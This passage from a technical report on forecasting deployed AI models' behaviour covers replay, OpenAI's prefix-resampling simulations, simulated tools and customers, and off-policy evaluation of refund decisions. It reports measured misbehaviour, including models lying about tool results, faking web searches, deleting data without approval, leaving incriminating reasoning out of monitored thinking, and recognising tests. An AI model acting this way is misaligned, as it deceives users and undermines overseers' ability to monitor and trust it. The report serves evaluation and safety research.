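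The safest response to a real divergence is to stop the replay. NovaFabric's mock replay ends with an error at any divergence, so no made-up information reaches the model. But the cases that stop are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the retailer replays all 10,000 requests and 1,000 stop, 200 of them among the 8,000 the old agent decided to approve and 800 among the 2,000 it refused. Approvals make up 80% of the original requests but 87% of the 9,000 that finish. If the new model changes the decision in 270 of the finished cases, the retailer might report that 3% of decisions changed. Over the whole month, the rate could be anywhere from 2.7%, if none of the stopped cases would have changed, to 12.7%, if all of them would have.

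The software could instead look for a matching call elsewhere. ZenML's tool can search every recording in the chosen set, which makes sense for information that all the cases share, such as the returns policy. But a search for the delivery photograph would return a picture of someone else's parcel. The correct answer to an identical call can also change within a case. For example, an order lookup made after the refund is paid should show the refund. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. A store that matches calls only by name and arguments returns the old text. Their system reuses a result only if the preceding calls also match, ignoring any marked as changing nothing. They built it to speed up training, but the rule applies equally to replay.

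A language model can also simulate the missing response. The travel-planning test environment in *GroupTravelBench* (2026) finds the eight most similar recorded calls and has a model write a plausible reply in the same format, which it stores separately from the real replies. OpenAI also uses a tool simulator when it replays production traffic. Simulation works best when the exact content of the reply hardly matters. In the coat case, the simulator would have to make up whether the parcel was damaged, and that could determine the refund. Returning an error is safer, and it at least tests what the new model does when the photograph is unavailable.

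The remaining option is to restore the system as it was and let the new call run. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that returns the recorded responses up to a chosen point, restores the agent's files to their state at that point, and then makes a real call to the model. The software restores only the files it has been tracking. Similarly, the retailer could restore a saved copy of its own order database but not the courier's system. In most cases the retailer would do best to stop at a divergence and count how often this happens, and to restore the system only for the few disputes that justify the work.

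### Aligning two paths

When two runs take different paths, the retailer needs to tell which differences matter. DNative-Twin represents each decision as a graph. The nodes include evidence, rules, tool calls, recommendations and approvals, and the links record relations such as which evidence a recommendation used. The system aligns the end points of two runs if they concern the same request, belong to the same series of replays, use the same version of the decision process and cover the same period, even if one run ends in a payment and the other in a review.

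A program then lists the differences in nodes, links, attributes and paths, and a set of rules sorts them into four classes. A difference is benign if the required evidence, the applicable rules, the authority for the decision and the type of result are equivalent. For example, looking up the order before the card instead of after it is usually benign. A difference is critical if it breaks a mandatory condition, such as the reviewer's approval for the $240 coat. Any other change to the evidence, rules, authority or result is material. A difference is unresolved if the program lacks the information to classify it.

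Pang and colleagues tested this by planting changes in cases based on real travel-permit records. A version that used only the graph labelled all 40 tool timeouts as benign, because the graph did not represent the state of the tool. In another test, 90 of 300 planted changes should have been labelled unresolved. The graph alone identified none of them, adding the state of the tools during the replay identified 60, and adding the results of separate checks identified all 90. The researchers had planted those results too, so the test shows that such information is useful but doesn't show how easily a company could obtain it. That test also contained no critical cases. The retailer's replay log has to record failed lookups, because otherwise a decision made without evidence may look the same as one made with it.

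### Evidence from automated driving

A deeper limit of mock replay is that the stored customer and tools in a refund case can't react to anything new. Researchers on automated driving have studied this problem for years. In an open-loop test, a driving system plans a route from recorded camera images, and the test compares the plan with the human driver's without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the system's actions, so each action affects what the system sees next. A mock replay of a refund is close to an open-loop test.

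Early studies found that open-loop scores were poor predictors of driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models and tested them in a driving simulator. Among the better half, the correlation between steering error on recordings and success in reaching the destination had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large but brief error in a turn, which was not apparent from its average. Adding recordings from side-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77, since these showed the road roughly as it would look from a car that had drifted off course.

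*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that a planner could be better than another at predicting the human driver's route but worse at driving. A simple neural network scored 86 out of 100 for prediction but 54 for driving among simulated cars that reacted to it. An older rule-based planner scored 38 for prediction and 77 for driving. The same kind of planner controlled the other cars, which may have given the rule-based planner an unfair advantage, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes. But it still scored 76 when the other cars followed their recorded paths, so that can't be the whole explanation. The human driver's recorded route, which by definition scored 100 for prediction, scored only 80 for driving when the other cars could react.

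More recent open-loop scores check for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, and they predict driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop driving. It found no reliable relationship for distance from the human's route, which was tested on seven systems. These are small samples, and the better score still put some systems in the wrong order. A cautious system called SafeDrive ranked third on recordings but fifth in the simulator, which penalised it for driving too slowly.

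Recorded traffic also makes some dangerous moves look safe, because a car that the system cuts off continues along its recorded path. This may explain why, among the 20 saved versions of a driving system tested in *iPad* (2025), those with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in the simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react.

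*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The method generates images in advance from positions near the recorded route, then gives most weight to the images closest to where each system's plan would have taken it. Across 83 planners, the resulting score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method.

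A refund agent usually takes only a few steps, so its errors have less time to build up than a car's. Mock replay should therefore be fairly reliable for requests that need one or two lookups, but it is much less reliable for long disputes, where a new question or a blunter refusal could change everything the customer writes next. The retailer could also adapt Cao and colleagues' method by collecting documents the old agent never requested, such as delivery photographs, while the courier still has them, so that many of the new model's unexpected calls would return real data.

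## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from past traffic

In prefix resampling, an evaluator keeps a recorded conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, deletes the rest, and has a new model write the next response. The part kept is called the prefix. For the torn coat, it might be just the customer's first message. Because the replay ends after one response, the recorded customer never has to react to anything new.

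OpenAI resamples hundreds of thousands of conversations at a time to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests its estimates against the released models' behaviour.

### The five steps

1. **Sample prefixes.** The evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keep each conversation up to that message. Because the draw is uniform, the sample has the same mix of requests as ordinary use.
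2. **Resample the next response.** The new model answers each prefix once, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit for new misbehaviour.** An automated system searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the measures and forecast.** The evaluators add any new kind to their list and fix the instructions for grading each one. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
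5. **Check after release.** The same grader labels real conversations with the new model. The evaluators then ask whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came.

In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of a behaviour when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r(X) is the rate in X's own traffic. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, so r(5.4 → 5.2) was the forecast of r(5.4). Both rates include only responses that the grader flagged, so if it misses a kind of lie both in the simulation and after release, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate.

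### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

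The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Two simpler methods served as baselines. One was OpenAI's existing test, which covers nine of the 20 categories and uses challenging prompts taken from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

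The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls these final forecasts pre-registered without distinguishing between forecasts made before release and forecasts made before seeing the outcomes. The published results correct two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, which the researchers found after seeing the outcomes. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was.

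### Results

The main comparison covers rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The nine categories with challenging prompts had 13 such changes over three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

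The extremism category accounts for much of the gap between the simulation's 92% and the challenging prompts' 54%. No model gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change at all three releases and were wrong each time. This is a weakness, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change, but it differs from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

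OpenAI puts the median error in the forecast rates at a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true figure was 10. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and a forecast of no change would reflect that too.

The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

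| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (forecast of no change) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own thinking text contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

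The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

To compare methods over all the categories, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K flagged responses out of N, the score is

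−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if chance alone had decided which method did better in each category, a result at least this good for the simulation would have come up about two-thirds of the time. The test therefore gives no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

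Common behaviours count most in this score, so a few of them determined the result. The simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools. It would have had the better overall score without fabricated facts, but excluding that category would be as arbitrary as excluding its best one.

The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories, where assuming no change is hard to improve on. Operators can't pick the better method for each category because they don't know beforehand which rates will change.

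The simulation also gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes.

The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer misbehaviour.

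### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release on prefixes from its own traffic. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

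In the first ratio on the right, only the prefixes differ, so it measures the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares the same model on the same traffic in simulation and in reality, so it measures the error due to the environment. The two effects can cancel out and make a forecast right by luck, for example if old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it.

Differences between the replay and deployment environments caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce, because the results of a web search or a file lookup depend on things outside the conversation.

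The change in traffic mattered less but was not negligible. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent traffic.

Operators can make this full calculation only after release, because it requires the new model's own traffic. But they can measure the environment's error in advance by resampling the old model on its own prefixes. For this check, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, gives median errors of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misbehaviour such as dishonesty.

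### Comparing one simulation with another

If the simulated environment distorts both models' rates in the same way, comparing the two models in simulation removes much of the distortion. Suppose the retailer's old agent told customers that a refund was on its way before submitting it in 400 of the month's 10,000 requests. When the retailer resamples the old model on the same prefixes, the model does this only 200 times, perhaps because the simulated payment tool never times out. The new model does it 300 times, which looks like an improvement on the recorded 400 but is 1.5 times the old model's simulated count. If the simulation halves the rate for both models, the retailer should expect about 600 cases a month from the new model.

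OpenAI adopted this kind of comparison for GPT-5.6. Three months earlier, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that the baseline mattered there too, and judged the overall change in misbehaviour relative to the resampled rates to be roughly "a wash".

OpenAI never fairly checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it later changed the simulation so much that the production rates were no longer comparable. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the old simulation and graders until the outcomes are known.

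### Whether models recognise the simulation as a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional tests, depending on the test. The traditional tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

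The researchers also searched the models' thinking text for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the response. They found it in 0.12% of production conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates on this and the other measures of test recognition. Unlike the transcript test, this search can't detect a suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

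Ordinary faults, such as tool errors and files that change unexpectedly, can also arouse suspicion in both real and simulated use, according to a comment on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which change files. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could do the very damage that the forecast is meant to warn of. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model, the tool simulator, supply the results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

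- **The original run.** An identical call could get the recorded result, and failures such as a lost connection could recur.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator could run commands on a copy in an isolated container, provided they needed nothing from outside.
- **A searchable store of calls and results from other tasks.** This showed what each tool's replies normally look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a call would probably have returned without changing anything.

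To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the gains added up. The original run is least useful when the new model takes a very different path. This divergence problem also limits mock replay.

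The score depends on the judge and the models under test. According to the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, mistook its own simulated runs for real ones 42% of the time. A convincing result can also be wrong, so comparing rates of misbehaviour gives better evidence. GPT-5.4's rates were similar when it reran its own Codex tasks and when it had done them for real.

OpenAI has also used the method on later coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without approval. Monitoring of staff use then found an increase of similar size. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol.

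The Astra figure is harder to interpret because the grader relies on the model's thinking text. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that the grader missed. But OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to try. Astra also did better in separate tests of whether it respects restrictions, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

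### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let their anonymised chats be released. The researchers resampled the last response in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models.

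Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's thinking text. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but this difference could be due to chance.

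WildChat is much less useful for forecasting how agents will behave. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. A public collection like this would be of little use to the retailer, whose agent looks up orders and sends payments.

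Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging the responses. Eleven of the models were also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models almost matched. Everyday chats could therefore reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, but both rankings might instead reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models.

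### Simulated customers at Nubank

Resampling a single response can't show how a customer would reply to it. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, addressed this at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, by simulating customers. A language model plays a customer with a particular problem and style, and answers whatever the bank's agent writes. It also makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, keeping them consistent within the conversation. The main comparison with real traffic used 1,000 simulated conversations, and a later search for a new model used more than 16,000. The "140M scale" in the paper's subtitle does not refer to the number of simulated conversations.

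In the simulation, tool calls that would change data never reach the bank's systems. It can therefore show that an agent asked for a replacement card without checking the address, but not that the card system was slow or issued two cards. OpenAI's coding simulation, by contrast, can run some commands on a real copy of the code.

Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real conversations for four past versions of a card-delivery agent. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but ranked the middle two in the wrong order. Simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulated scores could also be far from the real ones. The worst version failed 55.6% of checks in simulation and 43.7% with real customers. The simulated customers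 also wrote much more than the real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation against 19.

Nubank uses the simulation to decide which changes to try with real customers, so it needs to find large differences between versions but doesn't need exact rates. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, passed this screening. In a live trial, it raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Nubank ran live trials only on candidates that had passed. The rejected candidates, like the refunds that the retailer's reviewers stopped, have no outcomes, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done better.

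### What the forecasts cannot show

A sample of past conversations will probably miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs independently in one conversation in ten million, the chance that a million conversations contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure, the sample would need about 30 million conversations, and the grader would still have to recognise the failure. The retailer's 10,000 requests have the same 9.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. Evaluators could sample risky conversations more heavily and reweight the results, but they would first have to know which conversations are risky.

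Old traffic also contains few requests for things that the old model couldn't do. If the retailer's new agent can change delivery addresses and the old one couldn't, last month's customers will rarely have asked for that, so a simulation based on their messages won't show how thieves might use this ability to redirect parcels. A larger sample of the same traffic would have the same gap.

Later turns are also missing, because the new model answers only once, often after several replies by the old model that the new one might not have given. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. However, they were studying ChatGPT conversations, and the finding may not carry over to long refund disputes.

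The forecasts in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards also leave out the governing layer and estimate only what the model itself would produce. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the product should have fewer violations because other safeguards stop some of them. The retailer could likewise forecast how many of the 2,000 refused refunds a new model would propose to approve, but not how many of those would be fraudulent.

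## Estimating the results of decisions that were not taken

Replay and prefix resampling show how a new model's decisions would differ from the old ones, but not whether they would be better, because the retailer's records contain outcomes only for the actions it executed. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of decisions made another way.

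### Why agreement with the record is not quality

Suppose the retailer tests two new review rules. Each would pay 100 of the 400 refunds that reviewers stopped and change nothing else, so each agrees with the record on 9,900 of the month's 10,000 requests, or 99%. But the first rule would pay the 100 fraudulent refunds, while the second would pay 100 of the 300 genuine ones. A rule that agreed with the record on every request would repeat all the reviewers' mistakes, including stopping the 300 genuine refunds.

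Comparing the recorded outcomes can also make review look unnecessary when it is preventing fraud, because the comparison leaves out the refunds that reviewers stopped. Of the 7,000 refunds paid without review, 140 (2%) were fraudulent. Of the 600 refunds above $200 that reviewers let through, 12 (also 2%) were fraudulent, which suggests that large refunds carry no extra risk. But of all 1,000 refunds above $200 that the agent proposed to approve, 112 (11.2%) would have been fraudulent.

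*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a review without new experiments, describes the same error in systems that route each question to one of several language models. If the system sends harder questions to the larger model, that model's average score may be lower than a smaller model's, even though the larger model would do better on any given question.

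### Matching against random decisions

Each record in off-policy evaluation has a context x, an action a and a reward r. For the retailer, x is everything known before payment, including the reviewer's verdict, and a is paying or holding the refund. The reward can be any number that measures the outcome, such as 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, in which case lower is better. The aim is to estimate what the average reward would have been if a new policy had decided every case.

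Estimating the results of decisions that were not taken is simplest when the old system chose its actions at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used a log from Yahoo!'s front page, where software had picked the main story for each visitor at random. The researchers ran a new selection method on each logged visitor's details. If it picked the story the visitor had actually seen, they kept the record. Otherwise they discarded it. The share of kept records in which the visitor clicked is the estimate of the new method's click rate.

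The method works because every story had the same chance of appearing. With K stories, a match has probability 1/K regardless of the visitor or the story the new method picks, so the kept records are a fair sample of all visits. An ordinary log doesn't have this property. If the old system had shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, most of the matches on sports stories would come from fans, and the new method's click rate would look too high.

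Li and colleagues checked the method on about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009. After correcting for visitors who became less likely to click when they saw the same story repeatedly, they estimated the click rate of the policy that was serving other visitors at the time. The estimates were very close to the live rates, both for individual stories and for each day. In later tests of methods that learned as they went, unlogged business rules shifted the live click rates, but by roughly the same factor for each method, so the comparison still held.

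With about 20 stories available at a time, matching discards about 19 of every 20 records. It also requires a system that acts entirely at random. That is tolerable for news stories but not for refunds, because the retailer would have to choose at random whether to pay or hold each one.

### Weighting by propensity

Inverse-propensity weighting works with any known probabilities, so the retailer can randomise a few decisions and leave the rest alone. Wu, Herlihy and colleagues (2026), in *GrowthHacker*, give the estimate in this form:

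V̂ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_log(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, π_log is the propensity, and π_new is the probability that the new policy would take the same action. If the old system rarely took an action that the new policy would always take, each record of that action gets a large weight, because it represents many similar cases in which the old system did something else.

To see why this gives the right answer on average, take one context x. Action a enters the log with probability π_log(a | x), so the expected weighted reward is

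Σₐ π_log(a | x) × [π_new(a | x) / π_log(a | x)] × E[r | x, a] = Σₐ π_new(a | x) × E[r | x, a]

The logged probabilities cancel, leaving the average reward under the new policy.

Suppose the retailer had used randomised release that month, so that when reviewers wanted to stop a refund, it still had a 5% chance of being paid. Of the 400 refunds they wanted to stop, 20 are paid, and 5 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The retailer wants to know what would happen if it abolished the review and paid all 8,000 refunds that the agent proposed to approve.

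| Type of record | Records | Propensity | Weight | Weighted requests | Weighted frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the usual way | 7,600 | 1 | 1 | 7,600 | 152 |
| Stopped by a reviewer but released at random | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| Stopped and held | 380 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The held refunds get a weight of zero because the new policy would never hold one. The estimate is 252 frauds in 8,000 refunds, or 3.15%, and 100 of those frauds come from the refunds that reviewers wanted to stop.

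The figure of 100 matches the true number in the invented example partly by luck, because it rests on only five frauds. A rate of 5 in 20 has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.097, or about 39 frauds when scaled up to 400 refunds. An exact 95% interval runs from about 35 to 196. One month of releases is therefore enough to establish that the reviewers stop some fraud, but not whether one stop in ten is right or nearly one in two. After a year at the same rate, the retailer would have 240 released refunds, and the standard error of the monthly average would fall to about 11 frauds.

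The standard error of 39 applies when the number of releases is fixed at 20. If the software makes a separate random draw for each refund, that number also varies, and the standard error of the weighted sum is about 44. Many analysts use self-normalised weighting, which avoids most of the extra error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records.

### Every action needs some chance of being taken

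These estimates require overlap, which means that in any case where the new policy might take an action, the old policy must have had some chance of taking it. The retailer's random releases meet this condition for the 400 refunds its reviewers stopped, but not for the 2,000 requests the agent itself refused, because none of those had any chance of being paid.

A lack of overlap is easy to miss because the formula still returns a number. If a new model would approve 500 of the 2,000 refused requests, the log contains no payments to match them, so they add no frauds to the total and the new model looks safer than it is. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Frauen and colleagues distinguish identifiability, which is whether the data could ever settle the answer, from how precisely a finite sample can estimate it. Without releases, the retailer can say only that between 0 and 500 of the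 newly approved refunds would be fraudulent.

The releases also have to be random. If a manager releases stopped refunds for customers who seem trustworthy, those refunds will be safer than the rest, and nobody will know the propensities.

### Releasing blocked payments at Stripe

The payments company Stripe has deliberately let through some payments that its fraud model would have blocked. It did this to measure how often the model was right and to test other thresholds, as Manapat explained in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

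Manapat began with a simple version, which releases 5% of blocked payments and gives each a weight of 20. In the talk's made-up figures, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe releases 5,000 of them and finds 4,000 frauds, which represent about 80,000 frauds among all the payments the model would block. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. By the same calculation, the retailer's reviewers catch about 100 of the 252 frauds among the agent's proposed approvals, or 40%. Only a quarter of the reviewers' stops are correct.

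If 5% of blocked payments are released regardless of score, much of the cost comes from payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe instead released more payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions were least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. Manapat suggested setting a budget for the fraud deliberately allowed this way, such as $10,000 a month.

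The saving makes the estimates less precise. If a company releases one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The retailer would face the same trade-off. Suppose 300 of its 400 stopped refunds are doubtful and include 20 frauds, while the other 100 are blatant and include 80. If it releases 10% of the doubtful refunds and 1% of the blatant ones, it should expect to pay 2.8 fraudulent refunds a month instead of 5. But the standard error of the weighted sum roughly doubles, from about 44 to 90, because each blatant fraud it releases now counts as 100.

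The retailer should also make the random draw once per customer or order, and keep the result secret. If it made a new draw for every request, a thief who submitted the same refund 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it paid at least once. Manapat recommended releasing or blocking a whole payment session together, because someone whose card is declined may try again.

The retailer can use the same weighted records to test any number of new models or thresholds, whereas a live trial tests only the versions it runs. But if it tries 50 rules on the same 20 released refunds, much of the best rule's score will probably be due to chance. The retailer should therefore check that rule on the refunds released the next month.

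### When a release is justified

To get a month's information, the retailer pays out five fraudulent refunds of more than $200 each. The other 15 releases go to honest customers whom the reviewers would have turned down, so most of the people affected are better off. The retailer also bears the loss itself. But in card payments, the merchant normally bears the loss from a disputed charge, so a company that releases suspicious payments has to decide who will cover the losses it allows.

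Randomised release is much harder to defend when a mistake would hurt someone who hasn't agreed to the risk, or when it can't be undone. If the governing layer blocks an agent from deleting a customer's database, the operator should leave the release probability at zero and accept that some questions will go unanswered. Treating similar customers differently at random may also need a legal review, even when the stakes are low.

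There is sometimes a cheaper way to get the information. The retailer could pick 20 stopped refunds at random, ask for the goods back and have an investigator examine each case before paying any refunds. It would get an expert's judgement instead of an observed outcome, but it would avoid paying the claims the investigator recognised as fraudulent.

### Adding a predictive model

The retailer could also use the direct method, which is to train a model on paid refunds, predict whether each stopped refund was fraudulent, and add up the predictions. This method uses every record, but the paid refunds may differ from the stopped ones, so the total can be badly wrong however many records there are.

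The doubly robust estimator starts from those predictions and uses the weighted outcomes to correct them:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ĝ(xᵢ, π_new) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here ĝ(xᵢ, π_new) is the predicted reward under the new policy, ĝ(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted reward for the logged action, and wᵢ is the ratio of that action's probability under the new policy to its logged probability. Suppose the model predicts 70 frauds among the 400 stopped refunds, and 4 among the 20 that the retailer released. Those 20 contained 5 frauds, so the prediction was too low by one. That error has a weight of 20, so the estimate becomes 70 + 20 = 90.

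The main advantage is protection against errors in either ingredient. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that the estimator's bias depends on the product of the error in the predictions and the relative error in the propensities. If either is zero, so is the bias. For example, suppose the retailer's log gives the release probability as 5%, but a software fault made it 4%. The three methods would then give these results on average:

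| Method | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 70 | −30 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 80 | −20 |
| Doubly robust | 94 | −6 |

Good predictions also reduce the standard error, because the weights multiply only the model's prediction errors. Even a crude model that gives every stopped refund a 25% chance of fraud would lower the standard error from 44 to 38. A model that reduced the squared errors to 40% of what they would be without predictions would lower it to 28.

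Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets, revealing the result of only one randomly chosen label for each item. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method was clearly biased, while weighting and the doubly robust estimator were not. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than the weighting estimates. However, the test favored both of these methods because the experimenters knew the propensities exactly.

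The estimate also depends on how the analyst sets up the predictive model. Wu and colleagues had language-model agents rewrite this setup, and their best-performing design improved the result in 78% of cases, with a median gain of 4.4% in those cases. However, the agents had access to the distance between each estimate and the true value, and the retailer would not know the true value.

### Why long paths are hard

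A refund decision can be treated as a single action, to pay or to hold. When an agent takes several steps that each affect the next, the weight for the whole path is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded steps, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Suppose the old agent took each of those ten steps with probability 0.4 and the new one would take it with probability 0.8. The new agent would follow this path in about 11% of cases (0.8¹⁰), but the old agent followed it in only about one case in 9,500 (0.4¹⁰). On average, the retailer's 10,000 requests would include about one example, so the estimate for more than a tenth of the new agent's cases would depend on a single record. There is about a 35% chance that the log would contain no example.

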